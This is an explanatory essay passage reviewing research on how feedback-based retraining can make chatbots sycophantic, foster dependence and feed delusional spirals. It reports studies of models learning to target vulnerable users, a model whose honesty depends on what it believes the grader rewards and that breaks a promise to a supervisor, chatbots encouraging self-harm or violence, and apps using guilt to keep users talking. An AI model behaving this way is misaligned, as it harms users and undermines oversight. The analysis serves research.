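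Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and date from 2024. Newer models are probably better at inferring a user's state of mind from subtle clues, which would make targeting easier. But they have also had more training for emotional conversations, such as OpenAI's work with clinicians, and this training might make harmful replies too rare for ratings to reinforce. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

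Two other differences from commercial training are at least as important. The conversations lasted only one or two replies, because training on exchanges of up to ten steps was unstable, so the experiment can't show whether ratings teach a model to build dependence over weeks. The simulated ratings were also the only reward in the main runs, whereas a company would usually combine ratings with other signals. The runs with 75% safety data partly address this, but they don't test a reward model that directly penalises harmful advice to the same users.

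There is some suggestive evidence from real products. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known early cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One was Chai, whose chatbot had talked with a man who then died by suicide. They think training for engagement could have contributed to the chatbot's behaviour. But with only a few cases, we can't separate the effect of this training from that of weaker safety measures or the kinds of users these apps attract.

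### Personalisation in newer chatbots

The notes in the experiment resemble the profiles that some chatbots now compile from a person's earlier conversations. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study of how such information affects a model without retraining. Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each, and then compared how five models behaved with and without this history.

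The history made four of the five models more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. Some models also became more agreeable when given random text from artificial conversations, so part of the effect may come from the length of the input. The models adopted a user's political perspective more often only if the history revealed something about the user's views. They inferred those views correctly about half the time.

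A user's profile can skew replies that may later become training data. It could also help the model learn during training which users approve of the extra agreement. If people with a certain kind of profile reward that agreement, the next model may agree with them more strongly. No one has tested these two effects together, and the 38 participants were not chosen for being in distress.

Some differences in treatment are desirable. A chatbot that remembers a user's manic episodes should be slower to praise their plan to spend all their savings. A profile might also record that Martin wants someone to question his gloomier conclusions. The danger comes from training the model to use such information in whatever way wins the user's approval.

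### Models that side with their grader

A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader, the process that scores its replies, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If a model acts only on its developers' preferences, the grader's preferences should not affect its behavior.

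In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that tempted it to use it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In separate tests on coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested. They suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but, in ordinary chat, rely on a sense of what satisfies users.

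This habit could produce another difference in treatment. In the therapy-like experiment, the user was the grader, so the model was rewarded for pleasing the user. A company's safety tests have a different grader, which usually rewards caution. A reward-seeking model might respond carefully to a message that resembles a test but agree with Martin, whose message doesn't resemble one, because users tend to like agreement.

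Not every model seems to develop the habit. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone may not be enough to produce the habit, though one negative result on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3.

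Recent theory offers a possible explanation for such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model. A rule like "encourage gullible users" earns reward only where such users give the ratings, whereas anticipating what the grader will reward works almost everywhere. Adding many new kinds of training task to dilute the influence of emotional conversations might therefore weaken the rule about gullible users while strengthening the habit of anticipating the grader.

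Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other dispositions, and it could be adapted to measure the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A developer could train one copy of a model on documents in which lonely users reward agreement, and another on documents in which they reward honest questions. If the two copies gave Martin very different replies, that would show that the model's treatment of him depends on the rating it predicts he will give.

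## How a model's replies change what users say next

A deployed chatbot's replies can enter the next round of training data directly, and they may also change what users write. Researchers call a deployed model's effect on its own later data performativity. If users sent the same messages regardless of the chatbot's replies, a developer could correct a problem in the replies once and expect the correction to last.

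The user messages in the data can change in three ways. Martin might write differently after months of the chatbot agreeing with him, for instance by stating as fact that his friends never cared about him. The mix of users might shift, as people who enjoy agreement stay and people who find it tiresome leave. Or people might bring new kinds of problems, as when someone who used the chatbot for spreadsheets starts telling it about their marriage.

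The mix of users can change a lot even if no individual user changes. Suppose that 10% of users often ask for reassurance, and that 90% of them stay from one retraining round to the next, compared with 70% of everyone else. If nobody new joins, those who often ask for reassurance make up 28% of users after five rounds. These figures are invented. Most of the research below concerns changes in individual users.

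### Chat logs from delusional conversations

The most detailed record of long, harmful conversations comes from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the 391,562 messages in these participants' chat logs, using a language model to label each one. Some participants answered a survey the researchers advertised. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The chatbot was mostly GPT-4o where the researchers could identify it.

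| What the message contained | How often |
|---|---|
| Signs of delusional thinking by the user | 15.5% of user messages |
| A claim or hint that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| A suggestion that the user or their ideas have grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Any marker of sycophancy | More than 70% of chatbot messages (more than 80% in another passage) |

The sycophancy figure is less damning than it looks, because the markers include summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. The replies to people in crisis are more worrying. After the 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence, it encouraged the user in a third of cases. (One passage in the paper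 gives 17%, which may be a slip, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7%.)

The researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions, so these rates don't measure how common delusional conversations are. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot's replies made anyone's delusions worse.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people recruited through the same channels to examine who was influencing whom. Their statistical model predicts whether a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

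log-odds = baseline + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + influence of the user's own.

A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next message. Each delusional message adds influence that fades, but the influence can build up when such messages come close together.

The statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds that a user's message would endorse a delusion by about 46%, roughly as much as the user's own earlier messages did. Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but their effect faded faster. The largest average influence was the chatbot's on itself, which nearly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. Late replies in these transcripts are therefore especially poor training examples for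 a new model, because many continue an earlier mistake.

This kind of analysis shows that one thing helps predict another, not that it causes it. A user whose mental state is deteriorating for other reasons might write more delusional messages and also draw more delusional replies. The labelling could also have contributed, because the language model labelled each message using the three before it as context. A delusional reply may have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. An experiment would settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues rightly considered it unethical to induce delusions in people.

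### How a rational user can be misled

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use a mathematical model to examine whether someone has to reason badly to develop such delusions.

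In the model, a user wants to know which of two answers is true and begins with 50% confidence in each. Every round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the answers, with a probability equal to their current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's stated answer, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
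4. The user updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The user therefore reaches 99% confidence in the false answer once it has received 12 more supporting replies than the true one. If q is the user's current confidence in the false answer, the chance that the next reply supports it is

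πq + 0.4(1 − π).

A reply is more likely than not to push the user further from the truth when the user's confidence, q, is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. When π is 0.5, this threshold is 60%. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never reached 99% confidence in a false answer. With a completely sycophantic one, half did. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users, so the harm came partly from the agreement, not only from the false information.

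Making the chatbot truthful helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to report. When a user states the false answer, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), even though only 40% of all evidence does. Users who were warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated how sycophantic it was, were misled much less often. But moderate sycophancy still misled some of them, and they found selective truths harder to detect than fabrications.

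The warned user is a fairer test of the claim in the paper's title, because the other user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. Neither user has any other source of information, whereas Martin could phone a friend and find out that the friend had been ill. The model therefore shows how a spiral could happen without bad reasoning, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

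It also shows how a spiral would alter the data. As a user goes from undecided to 99% confident in the false answer, the share of their messages that state it rises from about half to 99%.

### When ordinary support feeds a particular problem

A reply that helps most people may harm someone with a particular condition. Reassurance can calm an ordinary worry, for example, but a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may soon need to ask again. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop" for a conversation in which supportive replies repeatedly reinforce the process behind a user's difficulties.

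One study looked for feedback loops between users and chatbots by simulating their conversations. A language model played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or emotional dependence on the chatbot. These simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. A second model scored the replies for risk, and its scores agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Risk rose as the conversations went on, fastest with simulated users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. Newer chatbots were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

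The researchers then replaced the first clearly concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the unaltered version. The effect was modest, but it lasted, which fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones.

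Neither result shows how a real person would respond, because the model playing the user had instructions to provoke unsafe replies. An earlier paper, *Technological folie à deux* (2025) by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, has a similar limitation because its users were also simulated. These users had varying degrees of paranoia and discussed an incident at work with GPT-4o-mini. The paper found that the two sides amplified each other's beliefs.

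### What randomised trials found over four weeks

Randomised trials give better evidence about real people, because chance decides which chatbot each person gets. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some participants got a "relationship-seeking" version, which expressed emotion and interest in the user, and others got a more distant one. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics.

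| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking compared with distant chatbot | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (such as wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions) | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The relationship-seeking chatbot also made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended. These average effects are small, but they are direct evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can change what people want from the next conversation. The gap between people's comfort with sharing on emotional topics and on political ones grew from about 4 points to 9 over the month. But a single conversation had no significant effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later.

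Participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the distant one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings from long-standing users might therefore reinforce this behaviour less than ratings from newcomers do, which could slow the feedback loop. However, Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. Some people would fit that pattern by chance, so the comparison between groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one.

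The relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had used the chatbot only once. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations replaced something more useful rather than causing direct harm.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the revised results, none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.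 People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't test whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

### The effect of the chatbot and the choice to use it

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes does not show that heavy use caused them, because people were not randomly assigned how much to use the chatbot. Someone who was already lonely and writes to it every night will appear in the data as a lonely heavy user even if the chatbot has no effect on them.

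Following people over time helps to separate the two explanations. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. The evidence is stronger that loneliness leads to chatbot use, and that effect is enough to change the mix of users even if chatbots make nobody lonelier.

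Other studies link AI companions to lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. A Stanford study, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), examined the well-being of people who use companion apps. Well-being was lower among users with few social ties who sought emotional support from the chatbot, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users* (2026). People may seek that support because they already feel worse, so neither result establishes that AI companions cause lower well-being.

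Several studies have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. In *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, Petrova (2026) describes research in which companions improved users' mental health but may have harmed their relationships with other people.

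AI companions may not be especially addictive for most people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming.

Some people feel that they have lost control of their chatbot use. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit communities concerned with the harms of AI. Difficulty regulating one's own use or emotions was the most common kind of experience, and many posts described attempts to quit or relapses. We can't tell from these posts how common the problem is, because one of the communities is for people who consider themselves addicted to chatbots. But some dependent users do try to quit,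 and if they succeed, their conversations would be missing from later rounds of training.

### What might change in the next dataset

The most direct evidence is for longer conversations. In Moore and colleagues' logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to write such messages. There is also evidence that chatbots can prolong conversations that users are trying to end. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as appeals to guilt, which significantly increased engagement.

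A model's replies could plausibly lead users to ask for more reassurance, but the evidence for this is less direct. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes dependent users who increasingly turned to AI companions for support and reassurance. One of them was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Kirk and colleagues found a greater self-reported wish to discuss problems with the chatbot, but this measure doesn't show what people wrote to it. None of these studies compared how often users asked for reassurance before and after a company changed its model.

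People may also be bringing new kinds of problems to general-purpose chatbots. Personal topics became more common among the rated Claude conversations described earlier, though this could reflect changes in who rated them. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and most of those had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

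A chatbot learns when to back down or reconsider partly from users who object, so a drop in challenges would be especially harmful in training data. Chandra and colleagues' model predicts that people will express fewer doubts as they grow more confident, but none of these studies counted how often real users challenged successive versions of a chatbot. Challenges could also decline because sceptical users had left. A developer could tell the two explanations apart only by following the same accounts over time.

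## What repeated retraining does to a model

Over many retraining rounds, a chatbot's influence on its own training data could grow, level off or fade. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies which of these happens. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) founded the field. One of the paper's examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

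### Stable points and optimal points

The theory starts with a map, D, from models to data. If a developer deploys a model with weights θ, then D(θ) is the data that people produce in response. For a chatbot, this would include Martin's messages and ratings, and also the gap he leaves if he stops using it. Each retraining round finds the weights that best fit the latest data:

next θ = the weights with the lowest error on D(current θ).

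Retraining doesn't change a model at a stable point, because the model already fits the data its use produces. An optimal point is a model with the lowest possible error, measured after people have responded to it.

The idea of a stable point is older than machine learning. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a widely published forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that at least one forecast can still come true after publication, as long as outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps.

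A stable model is not necessarily good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a developer collects at a stable point never contradict the model. For example, if a chatbot agrees with everyone and the people who dislike this leave, those who stay approve of it, and retraining on their ratings produces the same chatbot. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions of social events are always achievable, no matter how the predictions influence people, but are often undesirable.

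Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the forecast to show how stable and optimal points differ. Suppose, with numbers added for illustration, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and that each percentage point above that raises the true chance of heads by 0.3 points. A forecast of 64.3% is stable because the true chance is then also 64.3%. A forecast of 75% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

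### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε × L < γ.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they can shift when the model's weights move by one unit. L is how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. γ is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises around its lowest point. People's response to a change in the model must therefore be weak compared with how strongly the data favour the best model over nearby ones.

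If two deployed models have weights one unit apart, the data they cause differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most ε × L. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature γ, that difference moves the bottom of the bowl by at most ε × L / γ, so the two retrained models are at most that far apart. If this ratio is 0.5, the gap at least halves every round, and at most about 3% of it remains after five rounds. All starting models therefore approach the same stable point. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is false.

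Language models don't meet these assumptions. The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss has many. For instance, swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the weights but not the replies. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, acknowledge that this kind of assumption fails for large neural reward models. Developers also stop training before reaching an exact minimum. They may change a model's size between versions too, which leaves no obvious way to measure the distance between the old and new weights.

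The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. After a year of nightly conversations, Martin may respond to a chatbot differently from how he did in the first week. People also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. The condition therefore identifies what pushes a feedback loop towards stability, but it can't guarantee that a particular chatbot will become stable.

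### Learning what users want and steering them

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into two parts:

error on the data it causes = error on today's data + change in error as the data shift.

Reducing the first part is learning, or fitting the model to people as they are, while reducing the second is steering, or moving people towards behaviour that suits the model. If Martin likes short replies and training shortens the chatbot's replies, the chatbot has learned his preference. If months of agreement leave him wanting more agreement, so that agreeing becomes a more reliable way to earn his approval, the chatbot has steered him.

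Ordinary retraining only fits the model to the latest data, so any steering of users is a side effect. A/B tests are different because each candidate model has its own group of users. If the test lasts long enough for the candidates to change those users, the company is comparing the models on data the models themselves shaped. A candidate that makes people more reliant on it could then win for that reason, even if nobody at the company intended it. This complicates the case for longer tests, which are more likely to catch flattery that annoys users after a week but also give steering more time to improve a model's results.

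### A formula for feedback

The convergence condition covers only weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines what happens when a model has a strong influence on its own data. The simplest version of the analysis uses one formula:

next = (s + b × current) / (1 + d).

"Current" is the deployed model's prediction and "next" is the retrained model's. The stable signal, s, is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. The feedback strength, b, is how much the current prediction adds to the outcome. The developer can choose d, a penalty on large predictions. In one of Hardt's examples, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. The video's quality provides the stable signal, and the feedback arises because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

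For a chatbot, the quantity could be the approval that a reward model predicts for a validating reply, if the developer keeps retraining that reward model. A higher prediction makes the chatbot validate more. Users may then come to expect validation, or those who dislike it may leave. Either change would raise the approval that the developer measures next.

Suppose that s and the first prediction are both 1, and there is no penalty. With b at 0.2, the prediction goes from 1 to 1.2 and then 1.24, and settles at 1.25. With b at 0.8, it reaches 3.69 after five rounds and settles at 5. In general it settles at s / (1 − b), which rises steeply as b approaches 1. When b is exactly 1, the prediction goes up by 1 every round and no stable point exists. When b is greater than 1, it grows without limit; with b at 1.1, it reaches 7.7 after five rounds and 18.5 after ten.

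A real approval rate can't exceed 100%, but Hardt shows that the same formula works for yes-or-no outcomes if the model predicts the log-odds of a yes. Approval then starts at 73% and settles at 78% with the weaker feedback or 99% with the stronger.

Suppose b is 0.2 for most users and 0.8 for distressed users, perhaps because distressed users have fewer people to check with about what a chatbot tells them. These values are illustrative, since none of the research on performative prediction described here measured b for distressed users. A developer who saw the numbers for distressed users climbing might add a penalty of 0.6 for everyone.

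| Predicted approval of a validating reply | Most users (b = 0.2) | Distressed users (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| After five rounds, no penalty | 1.25 | 3.69 |
| Where it settles, no penalty | 1.25 | 5 |
| Where it settles, penalty of 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.25 |

The penalty lowers the value for distressed users to 1.25, which was the other group's value without a penalty. But it also lowers the other group's value to 0.71, below the 1 that their own wishes support, so the chatbot would learn to offer them too little comfort. A penalty equal to b would cancel the feedback and return the prediction to s, but the developer would then need a different penalty for each group and would have to know which group each user belonged to.

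A developer could in principle estimate b from three successive models. In the second group, the prediction first rises by 0.8 and then by 0.64. Without a penalty, b is the second rise divided by the first, or 0.8. The developer could then calculate that the prediction would approach 5 when it had only reached 2.44. Hardt warns that this calculation fails if s or b changes between rounds. The method would also be hard to apply to an update like the April 2025 one to GPT-4o, which combined several training changes.

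The formula also implies that a one-off correction won't last. If the developer resets the second group's prediction to 1 but leaves s, b and d unchanged, the prediction will return to 3.69 after five rounds. Rolling back a sycophantic model, as OpenAI did, removes the immediate problem, but it could return if the developer uses the same ratings in the same way.

### What retraining converges on

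Hardt finds this mathematics hopeful because, if b is the same for every kind of reply, feedback inflates all the predictions by the same factor and leaves their ranking as it was in the stable signal. If feedback is too strong for the predictions to settle, the developer can rescale the whole set to a fixed size after each round, so that only their relative sizes carry over. Those relative sizes, which Hardt calls the direction, then converge on the direction of the stable signal however large b is, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. For example, even if clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on the items' quality, retraining will eventually rank them by quality.

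This can take a long time. Suppose that without the chatbot's influence, users would value a reply that gently questions Martin's belief three times as much as one that endorses it, but that the first model starts with the opposite ratio. If the model's influence is nine times as strong as the stable signal, the gentle reply doesn't overtake the endorsing one until the eighth round. At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, that would take more than a year and a half.

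The result also holds only if feedback is equally strong for all inputs. In the table, both groups have a stable signal of 1, but without a penalty they settle at 1.25 and 5. Hardt notes that when b varies between inputs, the stable point may not keep the direction of the stable signal. If feedback is stronger for distressed users, retraining could exaggerate their wish for validation relative to everyone else's.

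A more basic problem is that the stable signal may not be worth recovering. In the video example it is quality, which a platform should want to find. For a chatbot trained on ratings, it is whatever users would approve of without the chatbot's influence, which may not be good for them. Long before he opened the app, a widower may have wanted to hear that his friends were to blame. If the numbers in the last example were reversed, so that users' own wishes favoured the endorsing reply by three to one, retraining would find that signal just as reliably. By the eighth round, as before, it would have turned a careful first model into one that preferred endorsement.

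Other stable signals might protect users better. A developer could ask Martin six months later whether the conversation had helped, or whether he had seen his friends. Hardt's result would apply to those answers too, as long as they didn't depend entirely on the model. So what the developer measures matters at least as much as whether retraining converges.

Users' own wishes may also shift towards what the model offers. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied this by retraining an image generator for 20 rounds on pictures that simulated users had selected. When the users began with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When they began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. The users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output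 each round, so repeated selection probably caused most of the change. There is also some evidence from real conversations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found a loss of conceptual diversity in chat logs that coincided with the release of new models, and treats this as partial support for the idea that people and models reinforce each other's beliefs.

### Repeated RLHF with a judge who never changes

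In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining on small but actual language models. They studied overoptimisation, in which a model's replies score higher and higher with the reward model while getting worse by the standard the reward model is meant to capture. For example, if a reward model slightly overrates long replies, heavy training against it can produce a chatbot that rambles.

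In each of the experiment's four rounds, a chatbot with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and chose the better reply in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices, then trained the chatbot to score highly on it. Since the large judge could score any reply, they could check whether the small reward model was rewarding what the judge preferred. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

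Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, pushing the chatbot far from its starting point made the judge's scores collapse below zero. By the fourth, the better methods kept the scores positive at the same distance. This makes sense because each round collected the judge's opinion of the replies that the previous reward model had scored too highly. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

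The results depended on what the researchers carried over from one round to the next.

| Choice | What worked best | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | Pooling the judge's choices from all rounds | Using only the latest round, or a sample of fixed size, helped less |
| Starting model for each round | The original fine-tuned model | Continuing from the latest model carried its faults forward |
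| Reward model | The latest one, trained on the pooled data | Combining reward models from several rounds added little, except when they were larger |

The model that each round started from made a particularly large difference. Chatbots that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average judge scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of earlier models worked better but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option, although it limits how much training can improve the chatbot.

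In these results, repeated feedback reduced accidental errors by making the reward model match the judge's preferences more closely. Those preferences stayed the same throughout, but a real user's might change in response to the chatbot. And if the judge had preferred flattery, the later rounds would still have reduced accidental errors, but they would also have made the reward model match that preference more closely.

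Gauthier and colleagues describe conditions in which the accidental errors grow instead. A model trained against a faulty reward model produces more of the replies that the reward model overrates. Those replies dominate the data for the next reward model and can reinforce the original error. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true value of every action, standard training first moved towards the best action and then drifted away. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, and a larger reward model did substantially better.

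The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Gauthier and colleagues' simulated reward model learned from only the 50 most recent examples, whereas the most successful version in Wolf and colleagues' experiment kept all its examples. Keeping old judgments may preserve a reward model's ability to score ordinary replies.

Gauthier and colleagues propose adjusting each reply's score to account for how training on that reply would change the reward model. Roughly, the adjustment lowers the scores of replies that the reward model overrates. They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions that invite common misconceptions. When they based the adjustment on the simulated judge's true preferences, the resulting model beat the standard one in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. When they instead estimated the errors from successive versions of the reward model, the figure was 55%.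 The smaller improvement is more realistic, because a company can't look up users' true preferences.

### Continuing from the last model or starting again

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that the starting model matters. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness and "bliss", a mystical and emotionally effusive tone. They then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's replies to people seeking advice about work, health and other personal matters.

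When each new model started from the original model and only imitated its predecessor's replies, the traits mostly held steady or faded. This supports the earlier argument that imitation alone copies a tendency without strengthening it. The few increases did not replicate reliably. One, an increase in sycophancy, recurred in only five of ten repeats with different random seeds, and in none when the researchers also retrained the first model in the series.

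Training on preferences had a different effect. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. In the main version of the experiment, they treated the latest model's reply as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to mimic users who keep favouring newer versions. When each round continued from the latest model, bliss and a superstitious optimism grew, in some runs to an extreme, while the replies often stayed fairly coherent. This growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. They didn't test sycophancy with DPO, and the preferences didn't come from real users, so the experiment shows only how validation could build up.

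A variation on Hardt's formula, which is not in Hardt's paper, helps explain why restarting works. In this variation, the penalty pulls the prediction towards an earlier value instead of towards zero. With b at 0.8 and d at 0.6, a pull towards the original value of 1 makes the prediction settle at 2. A pull towards the previous round's value only slows the climb, and the prediction still settles at 5. In RLHF, the term that keeps a new model close to an older one has a similar role. It can limit the change in a single round whichever older model the developer chooses, but it can limit drift over many rounds only if the developer uses the same older model each time.

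Restarting from the base model each round may also help when the mix of users changes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, trained models to continue news articles. They reduced the share of left-leaning articles each round to imitate a group of users who leave because the model serves them badly. When they trained a Llama model from its latest version each round, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56% to 71% in three rounds. With human-written text in the same changing mix, it rose only to 60%, so most of the increase came from training on the model's own writing. With restarts, the bias grew more slowly, and the changing mix made little difference.

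Restarting resets only the model's weights. Replies from earlier models can remain in the training data, as when OpenAI found goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Restarting also doesn't change the users. If Martin has grown used to agreement, he will expect it from the restarted model too, and his ratings will reflect that from the start.

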